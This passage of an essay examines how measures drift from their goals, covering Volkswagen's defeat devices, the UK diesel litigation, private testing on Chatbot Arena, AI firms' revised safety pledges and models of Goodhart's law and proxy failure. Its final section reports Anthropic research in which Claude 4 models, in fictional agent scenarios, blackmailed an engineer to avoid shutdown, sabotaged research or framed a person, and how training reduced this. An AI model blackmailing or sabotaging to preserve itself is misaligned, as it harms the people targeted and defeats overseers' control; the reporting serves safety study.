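According to the statement of facts, an engineer warned colleagues by email in May 2006 that the software function was "pure" cycle-beating and that they could not use it in that form for the American project. That autumn, other engineers also objected. At a meeting around November, a supervisor in charge of engine development decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

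In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road. They used a document to explain the software to two supervisors, each of whom told them to destroy it. The engineers then refined the software to detect from the steering wheel's angle whether a car was on rollers, where nobody turns the wheel. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the cars.

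In 2014 a West Virginia University study found that two Volkswagen models polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Company employees gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. In August 2015 one of them ignored instructions and revealed that some cars controlled their emissions differently during laboratory tests. The road measurements had shown a gap between the indicator, laboratory emissions, and the goal, low emissions on the road, but they could not show what caused it.

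### Other carmakers and the limits of the test

Engine software commonly adjusts emissions controls to conditions such as temperature and speed, which can be justified, for example to protect the engine. About 1.6 million people have brought claims in England against Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault-Nissan and other manufacturers, alleging that their diesel cars also contained illegal defeat devices. The carmakers say their settings complied with the rules.

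The judge, Sara Cockerill, ruled on the main legal questions in July 2026. The High Court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), says both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the test's emissions limits outside the test. A carmaker could therefore tune an engine to pass and lawfully let it pollute more elsewhere, as long as it did not fit a defeat device, but the two sides disagreed about what counts as one.

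Cockerill held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and be intended to make the emissions controls work differently when it does. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) quotes her phrase "intentional and/or impermissible purpose". Showing that the controls worked less well outside the test was not enough. She rejected most of the allegations but ruled against a coolant temperature device in some Mercedes cars and a fuel injection strategy in some Peugeot-Citroën cars.

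The number of defeat devices depends heavily on this definition. The High Court concluded that, under a different reading of the law, most of the allegations would still fail, but the claimants would establish more devices, including some in the cars of every lead manufacturer. American law, as the Volkswagen plea agreement describes it, relies more on effects. A device that senses driving conditions and adjusts the emissions controls is a defeat device if it makes those controls less effective in normal use and no exception applies, such as a need to protect the vehicle from damage. That definition does not require intent to deceive a regulator.

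Leigh Day (2026), a law firm acting for the claimants, reports that Cockerill was not persuaded that the Mercedes device changed the test vehicle's nitrogen oxide emissions in practice. If so, the device met the legal test of intention without proof that it made the indicator misleading. The firm also notes that Cockerill declined to follow several decisions of the European Union's highest court, so British law now differs from the law in much of Europe. In *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026), the firm announces that it will seek permission to appeal. The High Court's *Various Claimants v Mercedes Benz Cars UK Limited and others* (2026) records that the claimants asked to delay the October 2026 trial on compensation while they did so.

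A carmaker can also intend a car to behave differently in a test without quite intending to mislead. If the officials who wrote the rule knew that cars would pollute more on the road and chose to regulate only the test, a carmaker that tuned its engine to the test did not deceive them. It may still have misled buyers who took the certificate to mean that the car was clean, and from their point of view the tuning can be manipulation.

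### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A similar dispute in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models by capability rather than safety. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores. The ranking matters commercially, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) investigated whether some developers had an unfair advantage in it. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete there.

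"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, found that developers could test several versions of a model privately, see the scores, and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Academic laboratories tested none, so the researchers suspected that the organisers had told only certain developers about the option.

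Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if nobody touches the data. The cause is regressional: the highest of *N* scores tends to be one that was lucky in the voting. Singh and colleagues write this as

E[max(*β̂*₁, …, *β̂*ₙ)] > E[*β̂*ₖ]

where *β̂*ₖ is the measured score of version *k*, and the inequality holds whenever there are at least two versions and their scores vary. Suppose that a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model, and that luck moves each score by a typical 10 points (one standard deviation of a bell curve). The best copy will on average score about 20 points too high. If the 27 versions really differ, and their true strengths also vary by a typical 10 points, the best score will be about 28 points above the average version. In that case about half of the lead is luck, and the other half is a real difference in how well the chosen version wins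 votes.

The researchers tried this on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between the copies, so the Cohere model's rank relative to those four depended on which copy was counted. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The team's simulations are less useful for judging the size of the effect, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

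LMArena disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and that the scores of the two identical copies differed by no more than normal statistical noise. The second objection is correct but does not answer the criticism, because a developer exploits that noise when it publishes its best score. LMArena's better reply is that people keep voting after a model's release. By its own analysis, 50 private tests add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage fades to zero as new votes come in. New votes do remove the luck, but the ranking may mislead people in the meantime.

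LMArena also denies that it favoured anyone. It published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and says any developer may test as many versions as capacity permits. It notes that it helped Cohere test nine. According to The Decoder, the organisers regard it as "a positive thing" if testing helps developers build models that people prefer.

Private testing that the rules allow does not cheat the organisers, but it may still mislead readers of the ranking, who may never have seen those rules. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best of several candidates is an ordinary part of building a model, and a developer that releases the version it chose is not misrepresenting what it sells. The case for calling private testing manipulation is strong when the developer knows that readers would discount the score if they learned how many versions it had tried, and keeps the number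 private for that reason. The figures for Meta show how many versions it tested, but not why it kept the other scores private.

A separate complaint about Llama 4 is that the model Meta entered in the ranking was not the one the public could download. Willison (2025) quotes the organisers as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the downloadable version. They said Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect", which describes a disagreement over the rules and does not allege fraud. Still, someone who chose the downloadable model because of the ranking would have relied on another model's score.

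The distinction carries over to safety tests. A developer could train 27 versions of a model, test each one for safety and release the one with the best score. That would probably be a sensible way to find a safer model, although the best score would be somewhat inflated. Developer A instead tested one model repeatedly and hid the bad runs. This selected for lucky runs, which raised the reported score without making the model safer.

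### Accusations about safety commitments

Most accusations against AI developers over safety indicators concern promises, where developers are suspected of changing the target. The main example is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta retreated from their pledges to pause unilaterally. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 Index called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute told Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

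According to the institute, some of the four give the explanation that a pause should depend on what competitors do. A developer can defend this in good faith, because if it stops while less careful rivals continue, it may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that these offers apply only if many well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on verifiable terms. It adds that the proposals do not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

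The companies' explanation is a reasonable argument about policy, but a weaker defence of the pledges as evidence of safety. A promise to stop even if competitors continued was informative because keeping it would have required a sacrifice. The developers already had competitors when they made the promise, although the race may have become more intense than they expected. Whatever the reason for the change, anyone who treated the original promise as a sign of safety should now give it less weight.

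None of this proves an aim to mislead. A hospital manager under the star ratings had to meet a target that ministers had set, whereas AI developers write their own safety frameworks and can revise them openly. The revisions do not appear to have fooled the Index's reviewers, who noticed them and objected, so weakening a pledge would have been a poor way to impress them. Grades depend on many other things, but since the previous edition, Anthropic's overall grade has stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind's at C, OpenAI's has fallen from C+ to C, and only Meta's has risen, from D to D+.

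Loosely worded commitments let a company choose a favourable definition later. With a vague danger threshold, for example, it can decide after seeing the results that its model has not crossed the threshold. The Future of Life Institute asks Anthropic to replace qualitative danger thresholds with numerical ones, and asks OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. A company with a vague threshold might also have avoided a number honestly, because nobody yet knew what the number should be.

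Even a clear red line can rule out less than outsiders assume. The institute recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, faced questions about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei admitted that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic had earlier given up a Pentagon contract over its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it does not seem to have invented its limits to excuse the strike. But a reader who took those red lines as a promise that the system would play no part in such a killing would have misunderstood them.

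## How measures fail when everyone acts in good faith

An indicator can stop tracking its goal even when everyone who handles it is honest. Luck inflates the scores that people select for being high. Rewards for measured work draw effort away from work that nobody measures. People come to mistake a measure for the thing it stands for, and whole fields shift towards methods that score well because organisations copy whoever succeeds. Only some of these mechanisms apply to developer B.

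### Choosing the best score

Suppose a team trains 20 candidate versions of a model, runs the same safety test once on each, and ships the version with the best score. It tells everyone that there were 20. Let *S* be a version's true safety and *E* the error in measuring it, such as luck in which prompts the test happened to include. Assume that the two are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is their sum:

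*X* = *S* + *E*

The variances of independent quantities add, so the standard deviation of the score is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the winning version scores about 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64. Safety and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average the winner's true safety is about 1.32 and the other 1.32 is error.

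Choosing the top scorer was still worthwhile. A version picked at random would have an average safety of 0, and a team that could see safety directly would get 1.87. Choosing by test score achieved about 70% of that gain, but the winner's score of 2.64 overstates its safety. With 100 candidates, the winner would score about 3.55 and have a true safety of 1.77, so the overstatement grows even though nobody behaves differently. A more precise test reduces the overstatement. If the error had half the standard deviation of safety, the best of 20 would score 2.09 and have a true safety of 1.67.

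Luck inflates the score in the same way when a developer publishes the best of several private results on Chatbot Arena, but this team has withheld nothing. A reader who knows how noisy the test is can correct for the luck, here by halving the score.

### When stricter selection does harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the goal plus an independent error, keep only the candidates that score above a bar, and raise the bar. They prove that whether this serves the goal depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. With bell-curve errors, raising the bar still produces a safer model. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when pushing the measure higher becomes useless for the goal, and *strong* when it becomes harmful.

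In one of their cases, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution, in which large values are more common than in a bell curve. Once the bar is above 1, no candidate can clear it without some luck, and raising it further does not improve the average goal of those that do. If the error averages 0.2, for example, that average stays at about 0.81. This happens because exponential errors are "memoryless", meaning that how far an error carries a candidate past the bar does not depend on how much luck the candidate needed to reach it, so a higher score among the candidates above the bar is no evidence of a better candidate.

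The result is worse if the errors follow a power law, under which huge values are rare but much more common than in the other two cases. As the bar rises, the average goal of the candidates above it first increases, then drops back to what it would be with no selection. This happens because clearing a very high bar almost always takes a huge error, and an error that large would lift almost any candidate over the bar. If the probability density of the error falls with the fourth power of its size, the best possible candidate is 1.37 times as likely as the worst to clear a bar of 10, but only 1.03 times as likely to clear a bar of 100.

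The scores of candidates who clear the bar are also misleading. When a power-law error exceeds a threshold, the average excess is proportional to the threshold, so candidates who needed a larger error to clear the bar overshoot it by more on average. With a bar of 10, a candidate whose goal value is 0 overshoots by an average of 5, and one whose goal value is 1 by only 4.5. Among candidates who clear the bar, higher scores therefore tend to belong to the worse ones.

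A bug could have a similar effect on a safety test. A scoring program might be unable to read the output of one version in a thousand and count all of that version's answers as harmless. A team that tests 20 versions will probably never encounter the bug, but one that automatically screens 10,000 will encounter it about ten times and put those versions at the top of its list.

A high overall correlation between measure and goal protects less than one might expect. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough guide that with a correlation of 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and that safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. In the example of the 20 versions, the correlation is only 0.71 and the team selects the top 5%, but this does no harm because the errors follow a bell curve.

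They also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The measure of the user's satisfaction underestimated this drift, although it had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. Of 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the one that scored best on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, while another scored 56,539. The simulation is deliberately simple, so it illustrates the danger without showing how common it is.

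Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a third label, *benign*, for cases like the bell curve, where the correlation between the measure and the goal fades towards zero among the top candidates but the goal keeps rising. They also drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. Bell curves are still benign without it, provided the goal varies more than the error. But they construct another case, in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is low, and selection drives the goal down to its minimum. The goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so heavy tails are not always worse.

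The two papers use "strong" differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve it for cases where the goal falls to its minimum, so by their definition the earlier power-law case, where the goal falls back to its average, is only weak. Neither paper establishes what kind of errors real safety tests have, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

### Rewarding one task out of two

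Developer B's problem was different, since luck played no part in its 5% figure. The standard economic account of such cases is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) by Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom. In it, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which reflect basic skills better than curiosity or creative thinking.

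In a two-task version of the model, the worker puts effort *t*₁ into the measured task and *t*₂ into the unmeasured one, at a personal cost *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured output. The worker increases each effort until a little more of it would cost as much as it earns:

*C*₁ = α and *C*₂ = 0

Here *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the extra costs of a little more effort on each task. A bigger bonus always increases *t*₁. Its effect on *t*₂ depends on *C*₁₂, which has the same role as in Miller and colleagues' example. If *C*₁₂ is positive, more effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other, so *t*₂ falls.

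The effect is strongest when the worker cares only about the total number of hours. Suppose a safety researcher is content to work 40 hours a week, however they are divided. On a fixed salary, the researcher will spend 20 hours on reducing false reports and 20 on file deletion if the employer asks. Now the employer adds a bonus for reducing false reports. Each hour moved to that task earns a little more and takes no extra effort, so the researcher moves all 20 hours, however small the bonus. The test results are accurate and probably much better, but nobody is working on file deletion.

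Holmstrom and Milgrom also calculate the bonus that would serve the employer best. If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measurement, the best bonus is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

The numerator is the value of more measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the displaced work is valuable enough, the best bonus is zero or even negative. The denominator reduces the bonus further when the measurement is noisy, because noise makes the worker's income uncertain.

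In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) review the economic research on incentives and repeatedly find that the risk of distortion calls for weaker incentives. They think this is why so many businesses pay fixed wages instead of rewarding measured performance. They also cite a large bank that began rewarding branch managers for customer satisfaction and soon found it was rewarding some of its least profitable branches.

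The same thing can happen at an AI developer that pays no bonuses. A research team has limited time and computing power, and its managers may give both to whatever customers ask about. The multitask model predicts which work will suffer, but the worker in that model knows that the neglected task matters to the employer, whereas B's staff had forgotten this.

### Surrogation

Surrogation means coming to treat a measure as if it were the thing measured. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied it in managers. Suppose a company's strategy is to win loyal customers, and it tracks progress with a satisfaction survey. A manager who surrogates will treat raising the survey score as the strategy, and will sincerely report success when the score goes up.

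In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Choi, Hecht and Tayler had participants act as managers and based their pay on either one measure of a strategy or several. Those paid on one measure surrogated more, meaning they acted more as though the measure were the strategy itself. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), they let some participants help choose the strategy, and those participants surrogated less.

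Results about pay are hard to interpret because people who earn more when a number rises have a reason to chase it even if they are not confused. The result about choosing the strategy is better evidence of confusion, since having a say in a strategy does not in itself increase what people earn when the number rises. But a short experiment cannot establish how strong surrogation becomes in people who work towards the same number for years.

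Science may offer a larger example. In a commentary published with John and colleagues' article, the independent researcher Milind Watve argues that academics have come to treat papers and funding as progress in themselves. Watve's example is type 2 diabetes, where researchers have published a great deal and received lifetime achievement awards but, in Watve's view, have not succeeded in preventing or curing the disease. Watve thinks the worst outcome is that a field can no longer recognise its failures. John and colleagues connect this to what the sociologist Robert Merton called "goal displacement" in 1940, but reply that the displacement cannot be complete in academia because so many academics complain about it. The same reply would apply to AI safety, where reviewers who give good test scores little weight evidently do not mistake those scores for safety itself.

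### How honest laboratories get worse

A measure can also change a field without anyone deciding to work differently. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, built a computer model of 100 scientific laboratories competing to publish. They assume that every laboratory has "the utmost integrity", never cheats, and never adjusts its methods in response to incentives. Laboratories differ in how carefully they work, and new ones copy the methods of those that publish most.

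Each laboratory has a level of effort *e* between 1 and 100, which stands for the rigour of its methods, and a power *W*, the probability that it detects an effect that is real. At each step it starts a new study with probability

*h* = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*

so careful laboratories start fewer studies. Its false positive rate, the probability that it finds support for a hypothesis that is false, is

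*W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

so careful laboratories make fewer mistakes. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

The table applies these formulas to three laboratories with a power of 0.8, leaving out attempts to repeat earlier studies.

| Effort | Chance of starting a study at each step | False positive rate | Papers per 1,000 steps | Share of papers that are wrong |
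|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5% | 5% | 78 | 36% |
| 15 | 76% | 20% | 199 | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 680 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. This is partly because it works faster, but mostly because it produces more false positives, which count as publications just as true positives do.

After each round of research, the model picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten, and the one with the most credit for its publications founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with occasional small random changes. Similarly, a successful professor's students might start their own laboratories and do research the way they were taught. Smaldino and McElreath ran each version of the model 50 times, for a million steps per run.

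In the first version of Smaldino and McElreath's model, effort stayed fixed and power could change. Power and the false positive rate both rose to 100%, so laboratories found support for every hypothesis they tested. Smaldino and McElreath call this unrealistic, since nobody could get away with it. In a more plausible version, institutions kept power at 0.8 and effort could change. Effort fell and false discoveries increased.

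Replication, or repeating published studies to see whether the results hold up, did not stop the decline, even when Smaldino and McElreath made conditions very favourable to it. Journals published every replication, each replication earned half as much credit as a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. The share of studies that laboratories devoted to replication rose from 1% to about 8%, but effort still collapsed. When the researchers fixed the share at 50%, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum.

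To find out why, they compared careful and careless laboratories in a simpler model without copying. With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average, but a few careless ones escaped detection by luck and had the highest totals. In the full model, the laboratory that reproduces is the best of ten, so these lucky few have the most influence on what the next generation learns. The same kind of noise that inflates the score of the best of 20 models therefore also helps to spread careless methods.

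The historical evidence fits the model but does not prove it. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, although statisticians had been urging researchers to use larger samples since 1962. Researchers might have deliberately kept their samples small to publish more, or they might have done their best with methods that survived because they led to publications. Smaldino and McElreath think both happened, but concede that the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

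They do point out that psychologists' common misunderstandings of statistics tend to make positive results more likely, while misunderstandings that would hurt a career are much rarer. Honest confusion should produce errors in both directions, so the one-sided pattern suggests selection. Competition for jobs could filter the errors this way without any of the confused researchers knowing it.

### When careful work also pays

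The decline in that model is not inevitable. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed one important assumption. For Smaldino and McElreath, a laboratory draws its hypotheses as if from a bag with its eyes closed, so effort has no influence on whether they are true. Stewart and Plotkin let a laboratory use effort to choose better hypotheses, for instance by developing theory or reading more widely. The probability that a hypothesis is true becomes

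*P*(*T*) = (*b*₀ + *b*₁(*e* − 1)) / *e*

where *b*₀ is the probability with minimal effort and *b*₁ is the most that effort can achieve. With *b*₀ at 1% and *b*₁ at 25%, a laboratory with an effort of 1 tests true hypotheses 1% of the time, and one with an effort of 10 does so about 23% of the time.

They simulated three situations without replication. When all hypotheses had a 1% chance of being true, effort collapsed, as before. It also collapsed when all of them had a 25% chance, because careful laboratories then had no advantage in finding good hypotheses. But when laboratories could move from 1% towards 25% by working harder, effort rose and false positives stayed close to the lowest rate that the field's methods allowed.

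The good outcome is stable because laboratories that cut corners there publish less. A laboratory that puts in slightly less effort picks worse hypotheses but is still rigorous enough to reject most of the false ones, so it has fewer positive results to publish. A laboratory that hardly tries finds support for almost everything, so it doesn't run short of positive results. The bad outcome is therefore stable too, and which one a field reaches depends partly on where it starts.

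Stewart and Plotkin found that the good outcome also requires methods capable of a low false positive rate and enough theory to separate strong hypotheses from weak ones. Replication alone did not produce the good outcome in a field that lacked theory, but in some cases a field with theory reached it only with replication. Their model also changes how effort affects the detection of true effects, so hypothesis choice is not its only difference from the earlier model. But bad science returned when they removed the benefit of choosing hypotheses, which is good evidence that this benefit is what matters.

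Both models concern scientific papers, so neither should be read as a forecast about AI developers, but they do suggest what to look for. If developers copy the training methods of whoever gets the best safety scores, competition can reward careful safety work as long as that work also raises the scores. But if a shallow fix scores as well and takes less time, shallow fixes may gradually fill the industry even when developers are honest.

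### The general theory of proxy failure

John and colleagues argue that cases like these have a common cause, which they call "proxy failure". A proxy is an output or property that a *regulator* uses to approximate its goal when it rewards or selects *agents*. Neither the regulator nor the agents have to be people. In their account of addiction, the regulator is the part of the brain that ranks possible actions, the agents are competing representations of those actions, and dopamine is a proxy for the actions' value. Drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain overvalues taking them, even though the representations have no intentions.

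They claim that a pressure towards failure arises whenever two conditions hold:

- The regulator's feedback depends on the proxy and has consequences for the agents.
- The system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that are partly independent of the goal.

Agents who look for ways to raise the proxy will tend to find the easy ones, and so will a process that tries variations at random and keeps whatever scores well. John and colleagues conclude that proxy failure can occur "without requiring intentions or awareness". They add that pressure toward proxy failure does not make it inevitable. For example, a company whose internal targets drift too far from profit may go bankrupt, and managers who can see this coming have a reason to correct the targets.

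John and colleagues give an example from marsupials. Some mothers bear more young than they have teats, so the newborns have to race for one. In 1920 a biologist reported 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. Speed is a proxy for health, but they argue that a weak newborn with strong forearms can beat a healthier rival that developed more evenly.

In a commentary on John and colleagues, the ecologist Peter Nonacs denies that this is a failure. A newborn that wins a teat but dies before breeding has gained nothing in evolutionary terms, so natural selection should balance strong arms against later survival. That balance also serves the mother. Nonacs makes a similar point about peahens that choose peacocks with extravagant tails. The tail may be a misleading guide to healthy chicks, but a peahen needs sons with attractive tails if the goal is many grandchildren.

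The philosopher Tuomas Pernu generalises the objection, arguing that what counts as failure for one system is success for another. An addict's dopamine system may be working as it should, and we see a failure only because we judge it by the interests of the whole person. Pernu also finds it misleading to describe something so basic in the language of goals and agents.

In their response, John and colleagues accept that failure is always relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent, and deny that any choice is uniquely correct. On the marsupials, they answer that a newborn has to win the race before it can become a mother. Since only relative strength matters, the newborns would be better off if they all grew smaller forelimbs, but they cannot agree to do so.

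The objection is serious for a theory that finds failures throughout nature, where nobody has stated a goal, but it has much less force against safety indicators. A customer who asks for a model that does not delete files has stated a goal, and it is a question of fact whether a test score is good evidence that the model meets it. The developer may have another goal, such as sales, that the same score serves very well. This explains why a bad indicator can survive, but it doesn't make the indicator any better for the customer.

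Other commentators give intention a larger role. Mihnea Moldoveanu, who studies management, argues that agents usually understand their work better than the people who regulate them, and can exploit the difference. In Moldoveanu's example, a salesperson earns a commission of 10% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter, 15% on the second and 20% on anything above that. Someone who sells $4 million a year earns $400,000 by spreading the sales evenly, and $650,000 by closing them all in one quarter. John and colleagues agree that proxies often fail this way, but reply that agents "do not need to be sophisticated at all", since selection also works on passive ones.

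The psychologists Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers describe a tenant whose landlord asks for some weeding, and who pulls out three weeds and stops. The request was clear, and the tenant understood it but pretended not to. Ullman and Bridgers want the theory to cover such cases, but John and colleagues decline to extend it because they want to limit it to proxies that can be expressed as a single quantity.

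The discussion also led John and colleagues to add a distinction missing from their original article, between *open* proxy failure, where the measure is poor for reasons unrelated to optimisation, and *closed* proxy failure, where the measure gets worse because people optimise it. Developer C resembles the open case, since the test never included long unsupervised jobs and C did not train for the test. B resembles the closed case, because the score became a worse guide to its model's overall safety when B concentrated on it. John and colleagues point out that the difference can reverse the practical conclusion, because relying more heavily on the measure may still do some good in an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse.

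The commentaries do not refute the claim that proxies can fail without intention. The 20 candidate models and the honest laboratories establish it, whether or not one accepts a single theory covering peacocks, addicts and bank managers. The wider theory is harder to test because it predicts a pressure that other forces may hold back, so an indicator that keeps working does not count against it. John and colleagues themselves say that one of its central ideas, that more complex systems are more prone to failure, "remains to be rigorously tested".

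### Developer B and the edge of good faith

In B's case, the multitask model explains why the staff neglected file deletion, and surrogation explains why they still believed B's model was safe. Luck would matter only if B had trained several versions and published the best result. Selection among organisations could explain how an industry comes to contain many developers like B, and it does not require anything unusual to have happened inside B. If customers choose products by the score, developers that neglect everything else will grow, and others will hire their staff and copy their methods.

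These mechanisms differ in how much the people involved know. Luck inflates a winning score whether or not the team has heard of the effect. Someone who surrogates cannot be fully aware of it, because surrogation keeps people from seeing the difference between the measure and the goal. The worker in the multitask model sees the difference and responds to the reward anyway. John and colleagues recall that Lincoln Electric once paid its typists for each keystroke, and they apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. The multitask model explains the typists' behavior as easily as an overworked teacher's, though few people would say that the typists acted in good faith.

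Knowingly following an incentive is therefore not in itself a strategic failure, but it can become one. Suppose a manager at B learns that the new model deletes files more often than the old one. The manager might publish this next to the 5% figure, giving readers what they need. Or the manager might keep the staff on false reports, sincerely believing they are the greater danger, and describe the result only as progress on false reports. That could be a bad decision, but it is honest. Or, because customers compare only the 5% figure, the manager might present it as evidence that the model is safe, knowing that it is not. Only this third case is a strategic failure, even though the model, the staff's work and the published figure are the same in all three.

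Many managers would fall between these cases, with a suspicion they have not followed up. Someone whose career depends on a score has a motive to believe that the score is what matters, and that incentive may help produce a belief held in good faith.

Honest people can also inherit a dishonest practice. Smaldino and McElreath note that cheaters may invent a way to exploit a measure, and that the method then spreads because it works. A student who learned from a professor to use small samples may think of them as normal science, even if the professor chose them to publish faster. An engineer who brings a training method from one AI developer to another may know only that models trained with it do well on safety tests.

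## Real improvement that does not extend beyond the test

Developer C's model became more honest in office tasks but not in long unsupervised jobs. This is a narrow improvement, meaning a real gain in the tested situations that does not extend to untested ones. It is not fraud, because the model did improve and anyone who repeats the test will get the published figure. But it is only a partial success, because customers will use the model for work that the test leaves out.

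### Ten situations, two of them tested

Suppose people use a model in ten equally common situations, and it fails 20% of the time in each. A safety test covers two of the ten. The developer trains the model until it fails 1% of the time in those two, but it still fails 20% of the time in the other eight.

The indicator falls from 20% to 1%, a drop of 95%. The overall failure rate is the average across all ten situations:

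(2 × 1% + 8 × 20%) / 10 = 16.2%

This is 19% lower than before. The model is safer and the work was worth doing, but a customer who assumes the 1% failure rate applies to everything will see about 16 times as many failures as expected.

If a developer instead cut failures to 16.2% in every situation, its model would fail exactly as often in use as the first developer's, but its indicator would fall by only 19%. Anyone comparing the two scores would wrongly prefer the first model. The first developer's gain is also easy to lose. It disappears entirely if failures in the eight untested situations rise from 20% to 24.75% while the staff concentrate on the other two, as may have happened to developer B.

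If the two tested situations made up 60% of the model's use, the overall failure rate would fall to 8.6%, and the test would be a better guide. It would be a worse guide if the most harmful failures happened in the situations it leaves out.

The training also makes the test less useful for finding faults. Before training, one in five failures happens in a situation the test covers. Afterwards, only one in 81 does, so staff who rely on the test will see almost none of the remaining failures.

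### Training Claude on scenarios like the test

Anthropic ran into this problem when it tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in three fictional scenarios, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why*. In each, the model works as an autonomous agent and can reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong: blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude 4 models sometimes did these things, for example blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

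The researchers mainly blamed the original fault on the company's safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model used no software tools. This training had worked well enough while people mainly chatted with Claude, but the improvement was also narrow. It did not fully carry over when the model acted as an agent, and this had gone unnoticed.

Their first remedy was to train on scenarios like those in the test. They had Claude generate thousands of situations with a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not act unethically. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these cut its average rate of misbehaviour across the three scenarios from 22% to 15%. The gain was surprisingly small, given that every transcript showed the right behaviour in a situation very similar to those in the test.

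Next, they changed the reasons the assistant gave. While generating the responses, they instructed the model, for example, to act openly and leave final decisions to humans, then removed the instruction before training. The assistant still declined, but it said more about its values and obligations. The best version of this data cut the rate of misbehaviour to about 3%. Almost tripling the data, to about 85 million tokens (fragments of words), cut it to about 1%.

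That is a fall of about 95%, as in the ten-situation example. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on automated audits, which cover a wider range of faults and which the researchers had kept out of the training.

The researchers then tried data that looked quite different from the test. In these transcripts, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to bypass oversight for a reasonable purpose, and the assistant gives advice. The assistant does not have to act and has nothing at stake. A set of 3 million tokens of this material, 1/28 the size of the largest set of test-like scenarios, matched the 1% result. The model trained on it also did better on an older version of the audit than the models trained on test-like scenarios.

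Using training data that differed from the test was not enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Other experiments also suggest that including reasons and variety in the training helps improvement extend beyond the test. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories concerned blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to the chat training also made a small but significant difference, even though the model never needed the tools.

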